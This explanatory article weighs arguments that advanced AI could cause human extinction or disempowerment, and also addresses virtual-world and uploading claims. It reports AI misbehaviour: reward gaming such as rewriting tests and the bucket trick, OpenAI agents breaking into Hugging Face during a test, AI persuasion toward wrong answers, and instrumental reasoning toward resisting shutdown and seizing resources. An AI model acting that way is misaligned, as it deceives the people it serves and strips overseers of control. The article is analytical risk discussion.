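# Could advanced AI end humanity or lead it to live in virtual worlds? The arguments on each side

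## What exactly is being claimed, and how did the debate reach the public?

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Scientists and philosophers have long applied the idea to asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Artificial intelligence has taken up a growing share of the discussion since the 2010s, and in September 2026 it became an ordinary political issue.

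Three claims recur in the public debate. One is that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their future. Another is that virtual reality could become good enough for people to abandon the physical world. Some people also expect, or fear, that computer copies of human minds will replace biological humans. These claims often appear together, sometimes in a single forum post, but they depend on different technologies, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

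### The technologies

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems are already better mathematicians than mathematics professors. A superintelligence would also need that kind of lead in engineering, strategy, persuasion and most other intellectual work. One expected route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing their successors.

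Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests might learn to rewrite the tests. Somebody will probably catch a small fault like that. The larger worry is that the same fault could occur in a system that people can no longer correct.

Full-dive virtual reality would need a very advanced brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by recording brain signals or stimulating the brain. Today's headsets supply sights and sounds. A full-dive system would feed all the senses through the nervous system, including touch, smell, heat, balance and the position of the limbs. It would also block or redirect the body's movements, so that someone running across a virtual field would lie still on a bed. The best-known thought experiment about such a device is the philosopher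 Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives you any experience you like while you float in a tank.

Mind uploading, or whole-brain emulation, goes further than full dive. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it, called an upload, on a computer. A full-dive user still has a body that somebody must feed and wash, but an upload has no biological body, so uploading raises a question about survival that full dive does not.

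### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Human extinction means the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. A disaster that killed seven billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because more than a billion people would still be alive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but lose for good the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any real say over where civilisation goes and have no realistic way to regain it. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A shift into virtual worlds, where most people spend most of their lives in computer-generated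 environments and neglect or leave physical life, is a separate outcome. It need not kill anyone, and people disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

Evidence for one of these claims is usually poor evidence for another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can act outside the limits people set for them, but it is almost no help in judging whether any system could cause human extinction, which would require killing even subsistence farmers and islanders who barely depend on computers.

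A months-long failure of power and banking across a continent would likewise show how fragile modern infrastructure is, but a claim of irreversible collapse must also explain why the survivors, with their tools and libraries, could never rebuild. Russell's example of disempowerment is an office worker who teaches an AI system to do his job, a pattern he expects to spread upward until machines run the organisation. But if the employer can take the work back, he has only delegated it. A teenager who plays online games for nine hours a day shows that virtual worlds can crowd out other activities, but not that they will keep him from having children later.

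Uploading is hard to classify under these definitions. If everyone underwent a scan that destroyed the brain, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct by the standard above, but the uploads might insist that they were the same people and had survived. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this case by treating the disappearance of a species and the destruction of humanity's future potential as different claims. They say that anyone who counts successors as a continuation of humanity must first define continuity.

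They also put the separation into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about by AI, let E be any of their three permanent endings, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all of those endings once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

To use invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of avoiding a permanent ending afterwards is 90%, the first term is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Anyone who quotes the 20% as the chance of extinction has left out Q and treated three endings as one. The last term covers endings that arrive gradually, such as a slow loss of control, and it could be large even if no disaster ever happens. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities. The formula is useful mainly for seeing which part of an argument is missing.

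### From a 1965 essay to a bestseller

The claim about AI dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

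Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, gave the wider field its vocabulary in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His scenarios included both a badly programmed superintelligence and a takeover by an upload that keeps enhancing itself, so the claims about AI and uploading have shared a literature for over two decades. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the control problem at length and popularised instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

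In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't describe how AI could cause extinction, which probably made it easier for people to sign. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described how it could happen and made the much stronger claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

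The claim became narrower as its audience grew. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered many ways of losing a good future. The 2023 statement and the 2025 book emphasized extinction, which was the version most people heard first.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model. In the post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

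*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure would do later.

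Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied to Coxon's resignation post that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Without that reply, the post might have faded within days. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both men were warning about systems that nobody had yet built. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon said on CNN that current models might hack into something and damage infrastructure but could not outsmart humanity.

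Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. Many readers saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder or, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, as fear marketing. Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying that he gained nothing from a higher valuation, since Anthropic's stock vests after six months and he had left after four. That rules out this motive for Coxon, but not for Hubinger, who stayed. The forecast could be right or wrong regardless of who stood to profit.

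Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) named two senior figures who then joined in. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was rejoining the organisation in a safety role, warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die". His words do not quite match the headline, since they describe an outcome that some people survive. Speakers often use the same terms for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* observes that some use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

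### From extinction to handing over control

Politicians adopted both meanings at once. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

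By November the argument had moved towards disempowerment, including the voluntary kind. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed insiders who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he favoured surrendering free will absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. His earlier remarks, as Mills quotes them, mostly concern particular domains, such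 as safety-critical decisions that AI might make better than people. Whether handing over such decisions amounts to disempowerment depends on whether people could take them back, which the two sides hardly discussed in public.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Two days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) overstates Anthropic's decision by describing the company as "halting development" of its most advanced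 models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks and quotes Amodei calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

The idea that machines will succeed humanity also appeared in these months, in an October column by Sanders for *The Atlantic*. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the column, reports that Sanders cited a 2017 essay in which Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and would either merge with machines or dwindle into a dead evolutionary branch. Sanders also cited Musk's comparison of humanity to a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Merging with machines is not the same as uploading, but the complaint is similar. Some powerful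 people seem relaxed about biological humans being a temporary stage.

### The virtual-world claim

Nothing comparable has happened to the claim about virtual reality. It circulates mostly on open forums, where someone asks a sweeping question and regular users dismiss it.

A 2018 thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Will VR destroy humanity?*, is typical. The original poster asks whether everyone will end up living in virtual reality, perhaps through uploading or brain-computer interfaces, and whether it will happen in our lifetimes. One reply is just "no" repeated six times, and another compares the technology to magic wands. The most interesting objection is that people who upload voluntarily and like it haven't clearly been destroyed. One dissenter argues that because people already spend much of their leisure on games and social media and much of their work in software, virtual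 reality doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to stop feeling like an inferior copy.

On Smogon, a gaming forum, *Will Full Dive VR cause the real world to be abandoned?* adds the assumption that AI has made work unnecessary. The main respondent objects that the equipment would cost too much, most people would not want it, virtual food does not feed anyone, and somebody has to maintain the machines. In *Would VR cause human extinction?*, on Physics Forums, sciencel0ver guesses that 1% of people would stay in the real world. A respondent guesses 99%, then "maybe only 95%". Neither guess is based on data, and a moderator closes the thread as too speculative. A summary at the top of the page reverses the respondent's guess and reports that 95–99% would prefer the virtual world.

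These threads also go from "most people would live in virtual reality" to "humanity would end" without addressing whether the people inside would still have children or who would look after their bodies.

### What sceptics say back

Sceptics answer all three claims with arguments about feasibility, intent or control. The feasibility argument, the most popular on the forums, is that nobody can build the technology. It has to hold separately for each technology, since uploading could be centuries away even if superintelligence is close. Claiming that a technology won't be built in our lifetimes is also a much weaker reply than claiming it never will be.

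Sceptics who argue from intent say that a machine would have no reason to harm people, or that people would not want to leave physical life. Sienicki and Sienicki respond to the first claim that catastrophe does not require hostility, because a badly specified objective, or a human who misuses a system that works perfectly, could be enough. The second claim is about what people want, so evidence can count for or against it.

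The control reply is that humans would notice the trouble and stop it by switching the system off, passing a law or taking off the headset. Russell asks how anyone could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than needed. A steady gap does not prove control adequate either, because the arrangement may have been unsafe to begin with.

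## Could AI become capable enough to threaten everyone?

Coxon and Hubinger's warning depends on a forecast that AI systems will become far more capable than they are now, possibly within a few years. People who make that forecast argue that no known law of nature limits machines to human-level ability, that measured capabilities are rising fast, and that AI now does part of the research that leads to better AI. Whether systems that capable would harm anyone is a separate question.

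### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and must fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. No known law of physics or mathematics prevents a machine from performing better. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and then kept improving.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, extends the point to other skills in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The best performer in a city of a million people will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred, and later generations with better tools often beat both. Evolution never selected people for their scores in forecasting contests, so the group sees no reason to expect that humans are at the limit of possible performance.

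This argument only shows that superintelligence is possible, not that it will arrive soon. To show that it could become a threat within our lifetimes, you also need evidence about how fast AI is improving and whether each improvement speeds up the next.

### When self-improvement explodes and when it doesn't

Recursive self-improvement is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose AI systems take a year to design successors that do research twice as fast. If the next round involves the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the total time is:

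1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

All the rounds fit within two years, however many there are. After ten, the systems would be doing research 1,024 times as fast as at the start.

Suppose each round is also twice as hard as the one before, because the easy improvements came first. Twice the work at twice the speed takes the same time, so every round takes a year and there is no intelligence explosion. If each round is only 1.5 times as hard as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and all the rounds fit within four years. If each is three times as hard, the rounds get longer, and the fifth takes about five years.

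Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general condition for this race between speed and difficulty. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. In simplified notation, the condition is:

s + (r × k) > 1

The three letters are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries is s, r is how strongly that rate responds to more capable AI, and k is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. In traditional industries from farming to chipmaking, s is well below 1, so they need ever more researchers to keep progress steady. The AI loop, r × k, would have to make up the difference between s and 1.

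Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't accept that Good's intelligence explosion is inevitable. Even if AI did all the research, progress could stall because new ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short. For example, if a training process has two stages of ten hours each and an AI system makes one stage a thousand times faster, the whole process still takes just over ten hours, so it is only about twice as fast. The slow stage could be experiments that need scarce chips or decisions that need human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

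### What the capability measurements show

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty. The tasks range from fragments of programming that take a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

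According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. That is seven and a half doublings, or about one every three months, slightly faster than the recent trend Anthropic gives of one every four months. At the older rate of one every seven months, four minutes would have grown to about 43 minutes over those two years.

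Then METR ran out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* can also list new models late or omit them. The trend line has fewer points than before because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January.

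Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is close to the trend since 2024. A figure from Cunningham and colleagues, based on Epoch's work, implies that the score rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would take about 14 times as much training compute with the older algorithms. But nobody knows how many points separate a good programming assistant from a system that could overpower a government. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had beaten humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

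The index does allow a rough test of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of the required amount. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on shaky reports of how much AI helps engineers. They also think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

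### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The companies publish several figures that sound similar but measure different things. Anthropic's June article reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure shows how heavily OpenAI is using AI assistance, but very little about how much the assistance contributes to its research.

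In December, Michael Sellitto, a policy head at Anthropic, said that Claude led about 0% of the process of building a new model at the start of 2026, 3% by March and 26% by August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). He thought that models might train their successors without any human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Sellitto's extrapolation assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work will be no harder to hand over than the first quarter.

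The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

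The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others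 go faster.

Staff at Anthropic gave much higher numbers. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate for some tasks, the overall effect could be much smaller. If half of a job becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job is about 1.8 times as fast.

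Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company did not believe it had reached this threshold. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic's estimate that month at 1.5 times or more, and the technical card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

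*Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing on 2 November that it might soon meet its threshold. In the 10 November version of the filing, Anthropic treats the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects from future models towards the threshold, so the filing doesn't prove that a full doubling had already happened.

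A doubling of pace is a single halving in the worked example. An explosion would need the halvings to continue. Neither METR nor Anthropic has shown that they will, and there is little evidence about the second and third rounds. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing during the year, whereas the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model holds both fixed. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

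### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks predicting text gives them too little understanding of the physical world and no proper way to plan. He has also argued that their errors compound. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying on course.

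That calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and try again, and the growth of time horizons from minutes to hours would be hard to explain if errors compounded in the way LeCun described. His point about the physical world is stronger, because METR's time horizons are based largely on software work and are weak evidence of whether AI could run a factory or a laboratory. Even if he is right about language models, his objection applies to only one way of building AI. LeCun is working on another, so his argument may be a reason to expect superintelligence later rather than never.

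Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable because they do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. METR's headline number is vulnerable to this objection because it requires only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker. In its first paper on time horizons, in 2025, METR found that horizons were about five times shorter when it required an 80% success rate.

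AI's unreliability matters less when its work is easy to check. A researcher who can automatically test 50 proposed algorithms needs only one to work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that can be tested this way, and less with changes to a model's basic design, which take a lot of resources to verify. They also cite company tests in which models generally beat people on optimisation problems but had low pass rates on complex debugging. AI could therefore become superhuman at code and mathematics while its other abilities improve slowly. Whether an AI with those abilities could threaten everyone depends on what an attack would require.

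### Would slow adoption hold AI back?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products through society. Researchers crowding around fashionable ideas slows invention, the need for reliability slows product development, and the need for organisations to change how they work slows the spread. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to reorganise production around it.

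Narayanan's evidence includes a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. He and Kapoor also looked at about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour in fields such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that tools can fail badly outside the laboratory. A hospital program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but later missed two thirds of cases.

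The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users. In one study the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without formal approval. More importantly, the group's forecast depends on AI companies using their own models for research, which they already do, and not on hospitals or factories adopting AI quickly. I find that reply hard to answer when it comes to recursive self-improvement.

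It is weaker evidence against the claim that the wider economy will adopt AI slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, which would make slow adoption protective. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because the agents involved were taking a test inside OpenAI's research operation.

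The other speed limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is the time it takes to learn from real-world experience. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers had to collect experience on real roads and couldn't let the cars make fatal mistakes. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may likewise require slow experiments on people. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the long development time reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. This answer is stronger for driving than for drug trials, where a side effect that takes five years to appear can't be observed sooner, however clever the researcher is.

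The two sides disagree less about self-improvement than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated research to increase gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. The AI Futures Project also expects a continuous increase, but a very steep one.

### Does "superintelligence" mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that you can measure intelligence on a single scale, especially across species. They would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always increased with tools. The AI Futures Project compares this doubt to denying that a machine can be larger than a human because size could mean height, weight or volume. Some cases are hard to judge, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The definition of superintelligence used here avoids most of the problem, since you could check task by task whether a system far outperforms the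 best humans.

A stronger objection is that many tasks leave little room for improvement. Narayanan contrasts chess, where people lose because they can't calculate enough moves, with medical research, where progress depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

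Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, a Claude model steered quiz-takers towards wrong answers more successfully than human persuaders did, even though the humans earned a bonus for succeeding and wrong answers reduced the quiz-takers' pay. The humans were not professional persuaders, so this was an easier test than the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Their prediction about forecasting is safer. The AI Futures Project concedes that they chose the example well and that there may not be much room to improve, but it sees no reason why the limit should be exactly the level of today's best human teams.

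### How earlier predictions have fared

Some confident sceptical predictions failed quickly. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Also in 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Since then, according to Anthropic's June article, models have gone in two years from low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Part of that rise may be memorisation, because OpenAI found in an audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Memorisation can't so easily explain newer research results, such as one Rodriguez mentions, in which AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

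Forecasts of the pace have also been too low. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model on METR's chart, Second Thoughts took the trend as evidence against the most aggressive timelines, but the trend then got steeper. People who take the risks seriously underestimated the pace too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

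AI enthusiasts have also made wrong predictions. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The job turned out to involve more than reading scans. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task.

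The sceptics' claim that AI can't yet do AI research by itself still holds. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work as an assistant, and McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

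## Why would an AI system harm people if nobody wanted it to?

An AI system far more capable than people would not be dangerous for that reason alone. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and is harmless. Anyone who expects a catastrophe also has to explain why a capable system would cause one when its developers meant well and no user asked for it.

In the usual explanation, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, so they can't be sure which goal a system ends up with. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions, and people use resources and could interrupt the system. A powerful enough system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to take resources from people and stop them from interfering.

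An AI would not need to hate people to harm them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The explanation doesn't require the AI to be conscious either. Stuart Russell asks you to imagine analysing a program and finding that it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious when it runs wouldn't change your prediction. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, uses Russell's example to argue that the danger depends on a system's abilities and objectives, and that making a system with limited abilities conscious wouldn't make it more capable.

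VanRullen allows that consciousness could matter indirectly. A conscious AI might feel empathy and be less inclined to hurt people, although empathy is a weak guarantee, since humans are conscious and still built nuclear weapons. The highest levels of intelligence might also require consciousness.

### Wouldn't a superintelligence know better?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis challenges a common reply, that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand that killing people is wrong. Such a system might understand morality very well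 without acting on it, just as a good fraudster understands honesty but still deceives people.

Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood the moral truth would feel moved to follow it. Bostrom answers that a system could be very good at planning and still lack whatever ability it would need to fully understand morality. It would be just as dangerous even if it didn't count as fully rational.

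The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a sand-counter seems a less natural starting point. Gallow also points out that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting one of the countless other things a mind could want.

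### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by entering a goal, and they can't yet read the model's aims from those numbers. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes this as a reason for concern, because a machine that nobody understands is more likely to do something unwanted. It also includes the objection that this doesn't tell us how bad the unwanted behaviour would be.

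Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top edge, so it stood the red brick on end instead of stacking it.

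A system can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and collecting keys was a good way to succeed in training. When they moved it to an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its behaviour in training had given no sign of the problem, because an agent pursuing keys would have acted the same way there as one pursuing open chests.

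This problem is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found enough calories and raised children, but it produced people who like sweet tastes and sex, and who later invented sucralose and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to depart from its training in the same way once it has new options, and to want something strange that nobody could have predicted. They conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

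The comparison with evolution leaves out much of what developers do. Evolution happened without a plan or any inspection of the results, whereas a company can choose the training data, test a model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no test can reproduce the situation that matters most, in which a system really could overpower everyone, and that nobody could retrain a system that failed then. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that the system would fail.

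Thorstad's main objection is that misalignment isn't always severe enough to be dangerous. A system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give very little weight to what happens to humanity, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything. The bucket and keys examples involve very simple agents, and neither shows a goal going wrong on anything like that scale.

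### Why different goals favour the same means

Suppose a system has a goal that will take ten years to achieve. It can do more towards that goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if survival is not one of its goals. Bostrom compares this reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, to filing a tax return, which most adults do without any inner drive to. He applies it also to acquiring resources and to keeping one's present goals, since a system whose goal changed would stop working towards the original one.

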